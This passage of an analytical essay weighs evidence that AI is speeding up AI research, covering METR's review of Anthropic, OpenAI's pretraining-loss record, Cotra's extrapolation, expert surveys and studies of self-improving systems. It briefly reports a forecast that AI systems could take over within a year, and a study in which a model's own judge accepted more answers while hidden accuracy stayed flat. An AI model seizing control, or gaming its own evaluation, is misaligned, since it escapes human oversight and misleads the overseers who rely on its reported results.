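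AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. A model can get much better at tasks with clear answers without improving as much at others, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

The finding also depends on the scores of models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models' scores could reflect a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out. Including the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

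A jump could still explain part of the result. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum user redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This counts against the simplest explanation of such a jump, which is that Anthropic just trained a bigger model.

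| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 times after the jump |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between Anthropic's 1.9 and the 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is only catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Some acceleration remains under either explanation, but 1.9 is too high for forecasting the whole field.

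Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence in the assessment that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for an intelligence explosion, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

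### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, and stresses that this is very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The reasons for the 80 percent estimate are redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below 50 percent. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips then deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

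software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve this, because chips for experiments are a separate input. But an incentive to buy more chips isn't evidence that Anthropic bought them. Data on its spending on experiments would settle the point better than any model.

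Anthropic's best-known automation figure measures how much of its research and development AI does with only high-level supervision. According to GovAI, that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. So if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, much of its contribution must come from work that people still supervise closely. The figure is a better guide to how soon research might proceed without people than to how much AI speeds it up now. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

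That extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in choosing goals. METR similarly found that AI can't yet do major work on the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

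Other evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

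Staff surveys can mislead because gains in speed can exceed gains in value, as METR (2026) explains in a survey of how people use AI at work. An engineer who uses AI to make twenty charts in the time one used to take, when only two are worth having, is twenty times as fast but perhaps twice as useful. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. After a later survey suggested a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent on it.

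### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly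 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's uncertainty is so wide that it makes little sense to treat 1.97 and 2 as different results. The wording mattered because the number had consequences under a company's policy.

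On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the assessment covers a single model and the prospectus describes where the research is going.

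The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's measurement as evidence of what has already happened. It does show that people who can see the redacted data expect the faster pace to continue. Their incentives are mixed, because a prospectus must warn investors about risks, but a claim of rapid progress may also attract investors.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

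On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, which shows how well its models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this ability is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He released the figures so that companies could begin to agree on a shared measure for safety standards.

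The measure is log-perplexity, or loss. If a model gives probability p to each fragment of text that actually comes next, then

loss = −(average of log p)

and a lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next fragment. Small changes in the loss can evidently go with large changes in what a model can do.

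OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws instead predict that the loss will fall by less each year if computing power grows steadily.

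Much of the difference between the sevenfold figure and METR's twofold one comes from the starting point. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time, mainly because of reasoning and better training after pretraining, neither of which this measure captures. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a burst of pretraining progress with a lull, and doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

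The data are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. It is also all code, so a company that trained on more code could lower this loss without improving as much at other things.

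The record doesn't show why the loss began to fall faster. More computing power, a new architecture, better data and AI-assisted research could all produce the same curve. Pachocki's suggestion about AI concerns the future. He says many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics. The figures do support METR's finding in one important respect, because they come from a different company and a measure that doesn't involve benchmark questions.

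### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

Anthropic's two years of progress in one year could have happened in very different ways, and the table compares two of them. It shows total progress since the acceleration began, measured in years of progress at the old pace. In the steady column, the pace doubles immediately and stays there. In the compounding column, the pace starts at its old level and keeps rising by a factor of 3.5 a year.

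| Months since the acceleration began | Steady doubled pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

After twelve months both columns show exactly two years of progress, so the total at that point is almost no help in telling which column is right. They differ by 0.3 years at the midpoint, which is about five points on Anthropic's index, given the trend of 29 points a year on METR's graph. That gap is about two months of progress at the recent rate, and the timing of a single large release could hide it.

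AI progress has sped up before without setting off an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links one such acceleration to a few months in which companies began to train reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. Progress sped up on three of its four metrics, but not on the fourth, a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. The new methods evidently helped with some kinds of task more than others.

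A change like that can leave the long-term trend almost untouched. For example, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on METR's measure of task length, attributes a spurt in the measure to companies rapidly increasing the scale of reinforcement learning until it caught up with pretraining. If the spurt ended there, the trend would run less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

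AI assistance differs from these earlier causes because better AI can accelerate the research that improves AI. But even a permanent improvement in researchers' productivity would speed up progress only temporarily if AI then stopped improving. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so progress slows towards its old rate. A pace that stays at two for several years would therefore mean that AI's help was growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

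### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from it. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She first works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become.

Progress in capability comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. Let s be the share of past progress that came from computing power. Software then has to go

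(2 − s)/(1 − s)

times as fast. That gives 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of past progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, in a model where doubling only one of them multiplies progress by the square root of two. Without extra chips for experiments, a two- to threefold speed-up would then require four to nine times as much research labour. Greenblatt's exponents give labour slightly more weight, so the same speed-up would require about 3.5 to 7.4 times as much.

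Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, rather than to each researcher having a team of ten, because teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate, although such reports have all the weaknesses of the surveys.

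In the last step, the extrapolation, more capable AI speeds up researchers further, they produce more capable AI sooner, and so on. In the table's compounding column, the second year brings seven years of progress at the old pace. With those invented numbers, superintelligence would arrive within a year only if it were less than seven years away at the old pace, so the forecast depends on that distance as well as on the acceleration.

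Much of the argument also depends on METR's factor of two. If the real acceleration is 1.4, the same method gives only about a threefold gain in labour before the adjustment for easier ideas. Tadepalli's objection would lower that gain further, since extra chips for experiments would have caused part of the acceleration. A smaller gain in labour from the same improvement in AI means a weaker feedback loop and less reason to expect it to compound.

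Davidson separates two conclusions that Cotra's headline combines. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. He divides the loop into stages:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour.
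- **From more labour to more research.** This is somewhat stronger. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck.
- **From more research back to better AI.** This is slightly stronger, because some recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning.

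Cotra's extrapolation is most open to doubt in the middle stage. In the earlier model of chips and labour, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 means that even unlimited labour can only double research output. If Anthropic's software progress really sped up 2.5-fold with no extra chips for experiments, that elasticity is too low. But at 0.9, unlimited labour could raise output at most 512-fold, so a bottleneck could easily go unnoticed now and slow progress later. Davidson considers such late bottlenecks the most plausible kind. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

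Davidson's position seems better supported than the naive extrapolation. An explosion needs all three stages to stay strong. There is now good evidence for the first, but the public evidence for the other two is thin. Davidson also says that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without compounding, and that society isn't ready for that either.

### How far this answers the sceptics

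In September, Naam argued that no runaway acceleration was visible and that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain one. The November data show an acceleration, at least at Anthropic, and AI probably caused a large part of it. But it isn't a runaway acceleration. Even a loop too weak to sustain one can double the pace of progress and hold it there.

METR's main estimates imply a loop strength of about 0.4 (a loop needs 1 to sustain itself), compared with Naam's 0.1 to 0.2. With an AI share of half, or with the 1.4 for all developers, the strength is a little over 0.2, close to the top of his range. These values assume the loop has settled, but it may still be speeding up. Naam was probably too pessimistic about how much AI helps, but nothing METR has published shows a loop strength above 1.

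### Readings that would separate the two cases

The next few releases should be much more informative than the last few. If the compounding column is right, Anthropic's index will rise by about 37 points between October 2026 and April 2027. If the pace instead stays at double the old one, the index will rise by about 15 points, and if it returns to the old pace, by about 8. These outcomes differ enough that the choice of trend line would hardly matter in telling them apart.

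The index may not capture them, however. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already get most of the questions right, and an index that runs out of hard questions will show a false slowdown. Public tests have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Pretraining loss doesn't depend on anyone writing harder questions, so OpenAI's curve could be a useful check. If its loss falls by about another 0.16 over the coming year, pretraining has moved to a faster but steady pace. A fall of 0.3 or more would mean it was still accelerating.

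Either reading would need to be compared with figures for research compute. If the pace rises only as fast as the company adds chips for experiments, that is evidence for Tadepalli's explanation, and the pace would stop rising if the company stopped adding chips. If the pace rose while the growth of research compute stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the software loop was compounding.

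The share of work that AI does unsupervised will matter most as it approaches 100 percent. Rising automation speeds up progress whether it leads to a one-time gain or an intelligence explosion, so a jump from two to three times the old pace before that point would fit Davidson's forecast without an explosion. If the pace stayed near three times once no human work was left to automate, that would point to a one-time gain. If it rose to five and then ten times while computing power kept growing at the same rate, that would be an intelligence explosion in the white paper's sense.

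## What probabilities experts give, and how far to trust them

The measurements so far fit both an explosion and steady progress at a faster pace, so people often turn to expert opinion, which is deeply divided. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave the argument for an explosion a little over a 40 percent chance of being right. Some specialist forecasters now expect an explosion in 2027.

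### What AI Impacts asked

Polls on the future of AI go back at least to 2009. Older ones, such as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's from 2012 and 2013, are now mainly of historical interest. The most useful series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

AI Impacts showed some experts the argument that once AI systems do "nearly all research and development", the feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. It asked them, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

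The table compares the answers 299 people gave in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) with those from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
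| **About even or higher** | 51% | 54% | 53% |

The last row hardly changed in seven years. With 299 answers, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the differences between the years could easily be due to chance.

The 53 percent includes people who think the argument is more likely wrong than right, because the "about even" band starts at 41 percent. It therefore doesn't mean, as people often assume, that just over half of AI researchers consider an explosion at least 50 percent likely. If answers within that band were spread evenly, about 42 percent of respondents gave the argument at least a 50 percent chance, and the median respondent gave it about 43 percent.

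Even 43 percent isn't a probability that an explosion will happen. The argument says only that the loop "could" have this effect, and only once AI does nearly all research and development. Someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but improbable could still call the argument correct. On the other hand, the speed-up has to cover technology in general, which is much more than the white paper requires. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously. (One chart in their paper prints the percentage bands in reverse, with "quite likely" next to 0–20 percent.)

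Respondents' views on the argument for an intelligence explosion stayed stable even though their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The argument starts from AI that already does the research, so when such AI will arrive needn't affect whether the argument is right. Most of the evidence that should affect it came after respondents answered in October 2023, including Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far researchers can replace chips and METR's measurements at Anthropic.

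### Other wordings, other answers

AI Impacts asked other respondents one of two related questions. For both, respondents had to assume that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence.

One question was about a dramatic speed-up in technology ("e.g. by a factor of ten"). The median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. If the chance rises evenly between those points, it is about 26 percent after five years, well below the 43 percent for the argument with a five-year limit. The two periods have slightly different starting points, but the wording probably matters too, because it is easier to agree that an argument is broadly correct than to predict that what it describes will happen.

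The other question was how likely AI was to become "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. These answers fit poorly with the previous ones. If technology will probably start to improve ten times as fast within thirty years, and AI already does everything more cheaply than people, AI should be quite likely to become vastly cheaper in that time. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the group as a whole doesn't seem to have had a consistent picture of the future.

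Wording had larger effects on answers to the survey's other questions. Respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do all *tasks* by 2047, but all *occupations* only by 2116. People who named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. In a forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether people first saw examples of very low odds.

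A difference of ten or twenty points between two surveys means little unless the questions were identical. AI Impacts kept its survey wording almost unchanged over the years, so its trends are more informative than any single figure.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates have moved earlier again. As the 2023 survey showed, earlier dates don't necessarily mean more belief in an intelligence explosion.

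*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. These answers also measure what researchers want, and people can favour slowing down because of a risk they consider fairly small.

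### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys of this kind reveal little about people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

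The experts agreed on a good deal. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the other risks. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

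Researchers can expect automation without expecting an explosion. Sixteen of the 25 researchers interviewed gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed with each other. This is a good way to collect arguments, but we can't infer from the results that 80 percent of AI researchers consider automated research an urgent risk.

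The main disagreement was between researchers at the leading companies and academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual.

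Each group was so small that a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern. In the much larger 2023 survey, academics and people in industry gave the same median probability, 5 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or something similar. But that survey asked a different question, and it counted everyone in industry, not just staff at the companies with the most advanced models. Both results could be right if the unusual views are limited to a few leading companies.

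Staff at one of those companies, Anthropic, expect more of AI than the general public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their own present work by then.

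### Why company researchers might expect more

Company researchers may know more. They use new models before anyone else and see results that their employers don't publish. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember earlier arguments that progress would stall, and that those arguments proved false. METR raised its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration when it included the latest unreleased models, which shows that private information can matter.

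Incentives could also explain the gap. AI companies depend on investors, who reward ambitious predictions, while academics depend on reviewers, who reward criticism in a field with a long history of failed promises. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher suspected that academics also worry about their funding. The interviews were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to give the expected answer, but people can still come to believe what they hear at work every day.

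Or the two groups may have differed from the start. Several participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies. If so, the companies would have many believers even if nobody learned anything relevant by working there.

We can't tell from the interviews which of these explanations is right. The four former company researchers had mixed views, but that could be because people become more sceptical once their salary no longer depends on AI, or because the doubters were the ones who left. Questioning doctoral students before they choose a job and again two years later would tell us more. If those who joined companies already believed more at the start, that would suggest self-selection. If the groups diverged only afterwards, knowledge or incentives would be the better explanation, and showing academics the companies' private data could then help distinguish the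 two.

Since the interviews, AI has taken over a growing share of AI research at Anthropic without any obvious need for a conceptual breakthrough, which supports the company researchers on that point. This is some evidence that they had relevant knowledge, although people who joined the companies out of enthusiasm could also have been right. It doesn't show that they are right about an intelligence explosion.

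### The forecasts of November 2026

Some of the boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Several of its members wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely "after all".

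Their forecast is mainly about what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

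They used several methods, which gave the following dates for the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

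The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. A superhuman AI researcher also might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of chips or the rising difficulty of research could still slow progress.

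Other people have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many people who remain sceptical. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported the revisions in the general press, under a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year.

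These revisions are not all independent evidence, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR assessment, and their forecasts share its weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues infer from the assessment that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli thinks possible, that figure would be between 1.4 and 1.5, and the forecasts should move back towards their summer levels.

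### The forecasting record

AI has recently tended to progress faster than forecasters expected. In 2023 researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems, according to VentureBeat. Within about three years OpenAI had a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. The same researchers expected AI research to be automated later than truck driving, retail sales or surgery. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, also found that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated.

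Even the AI Futures Project underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove the model was bad. But this was the most aggressive version, and the others gave even lower odds.

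We can't conclude that every forecast should move earlier. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 milestone questions from 2016 and found that researchers' forecasts for 15 of them had moved later. Forecasters who overcorrect for one mistake can easily make the opposite one. Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman researcher moved forward by a year or more in under three months, so it could change again.

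A good record of predicting when AI will reach particular abilities would also be only indirect evidence that someone can predict an explosion. Someone could correctly predict when AI will write a publishable paper and be wrong about whether a million such systems would make progress accelerate. Nobody has a record on that question, because AI has never done all the research. It also isn't clear which experts to ask. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent.

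### Respectable, probable or merely disputed?

A 2023 survey by AI Impacts is good evidence that AI researchers take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Of those who answered, 77 percent gave the argument for it more than a 20 percent chance of being right. Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part, so enthusiasts could have been overrepresented. But that seems less likely because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants received $50, and only about 8 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

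Even on the very pessimistic assumption that everyone who didn't reply would have chosen "quite unlikely", nearly 12 percent of the researchers AI Impacts reached, or about 2,100 people, would still give the argument a probability above 20 percent. An idea with that much support among people who publish at the field's main venues isn't a fringe belief, though many of them may be wrong about it.

The same data are poor evidence that an explosion is probable. Most respondents hadn't studied the question closely, and its wording affects their answers. An answer of "about even" can mean that the respondent has no idea. The specialist forecasters have studied the question in detail, but they are few, they rely largely on the same evidence, and some became prominent by predicting rapid progress.

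The surveys' clearest finding is that researchers disagree. In the 2023 survey, every band except "quite likely" received between 20 and 24 percent of the answers. Averaging the answers gives about 44 percent, but there is little reason to prefer that number to 30 or 60. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent or 95 percent could still be right, but should be able to point to evidence that these researchers lacked or misjudged.

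Grace doesn't recommend acting on the exact figures either. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, she calls them rough estimates and says it is often better to respond with "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the issues. She also points out that many people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about catastrophe. The surveys refuted that assumption, and could do so even if the researchers' guesses were inaccurate.

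## What academics have studied and what they should study next

Many AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but few have studied how likely one is. Papers on self-improving AI became common in 2026. Most describe attempts to build such systems, and very few test whether the improvements compound.

### From a neglected paper to conference workshops

Academics largely ignored Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, even though he was an eminent statistician. Chalmers suspected in 2010 that they found the idea too speculative. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) adds that AI researchers had learned to stress rigorous results and avoid predictions because their field had twice lost its reputation by promising too much. He was taken aback in 2017 when a stranger at a meeting at Asilomar asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would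 happen.

The symposium on Chalmers's paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and later as a book, was an early attempt to bring the subject into universities. By Chalmers's count, the contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, but only one economist. In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of papers with short replies by critics. Chalmers's article has been cited 427 times, a lot for a philosophy paper. On his web page *papers on AI and computation*, he writes that the argument "holds up pretty well".

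Two institutes gave academics a more permanent place to study the subject, as one possible catastrophe among several. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and GovAI began there. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012.

Economists began studying self-improvement later. Cunningham and colleagues trace their field's work on it to the 2017 model by Aghion and his co-authors and a 2023 report by Davidson. Seven of their paper's nine authors work at universities, including Stanford, MIT and Yale, and METR gave them financial support.

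Machine learning researchers now write most of the papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. It was one of 40 workshops that ICLR (2026) chose from 135 proposals. The organisers came from universities and from companies such as ByteDance, and ICLR lists Tencent and Meta as sponsors. NeurIPS, another main conference, scheduled its first workshop on autonomous research, *AutoResearch 2026*, for December.

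The Rio workshop accepted 110 papers, and ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists the titles of 106. Their topics include four-legged robots, database queries and medical reasoning, but none of the titles mentions an intelligence explosion. This isn't surprising, because the workshop was about how to build what ICLR called "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". Someone can write a good paper about that without asking how fast the improvements would come.

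Larger counts give similar results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, but it includes work on models that merely correct their own answers. Only 139 of the papers are about AI that does research.

### Four tests of the central premise

For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 114 studies of self-improving systems in full. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as an example of recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the experiments supported these claims.

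An intelligence explosion requires a system to get better at improving itself, but a higher final score shows only that it has got better at its tasks. To test whether it has also got better at improving itself, researchers can run what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They give an early and a late version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported a related comparison, but only 4 compared early and late versions in this way.

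Many of the studies had more basic weaknesses. Only 60 percent of the 90 studies tested their system on tasks they hadn't used to choose between changes. Only 22 percent checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, so luck could explain much of what the rest found. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

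A series of swap tests would come close to testing Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Suppose the first version of a procedure needs 100 hours of computing to bring a system up to a given standard, the second needs 80 and the third needs 50. The gains from one version to the next would be growing. If the third needed 78 hours, they would be shrinking. Comparing computing time also avoids having to measure each improvement in points of intelligence.

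Many of these systems rewrite only their prompts or the software around a fixed model. They may stop improving because that model can't change, and such a stall tells us little about a company that trains a new model every few months. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that better agents aren't necessarily better at producing further improvements. Their survey lists the intelligence explosion last among five directions for future work.

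### Why both sides can explain the same data

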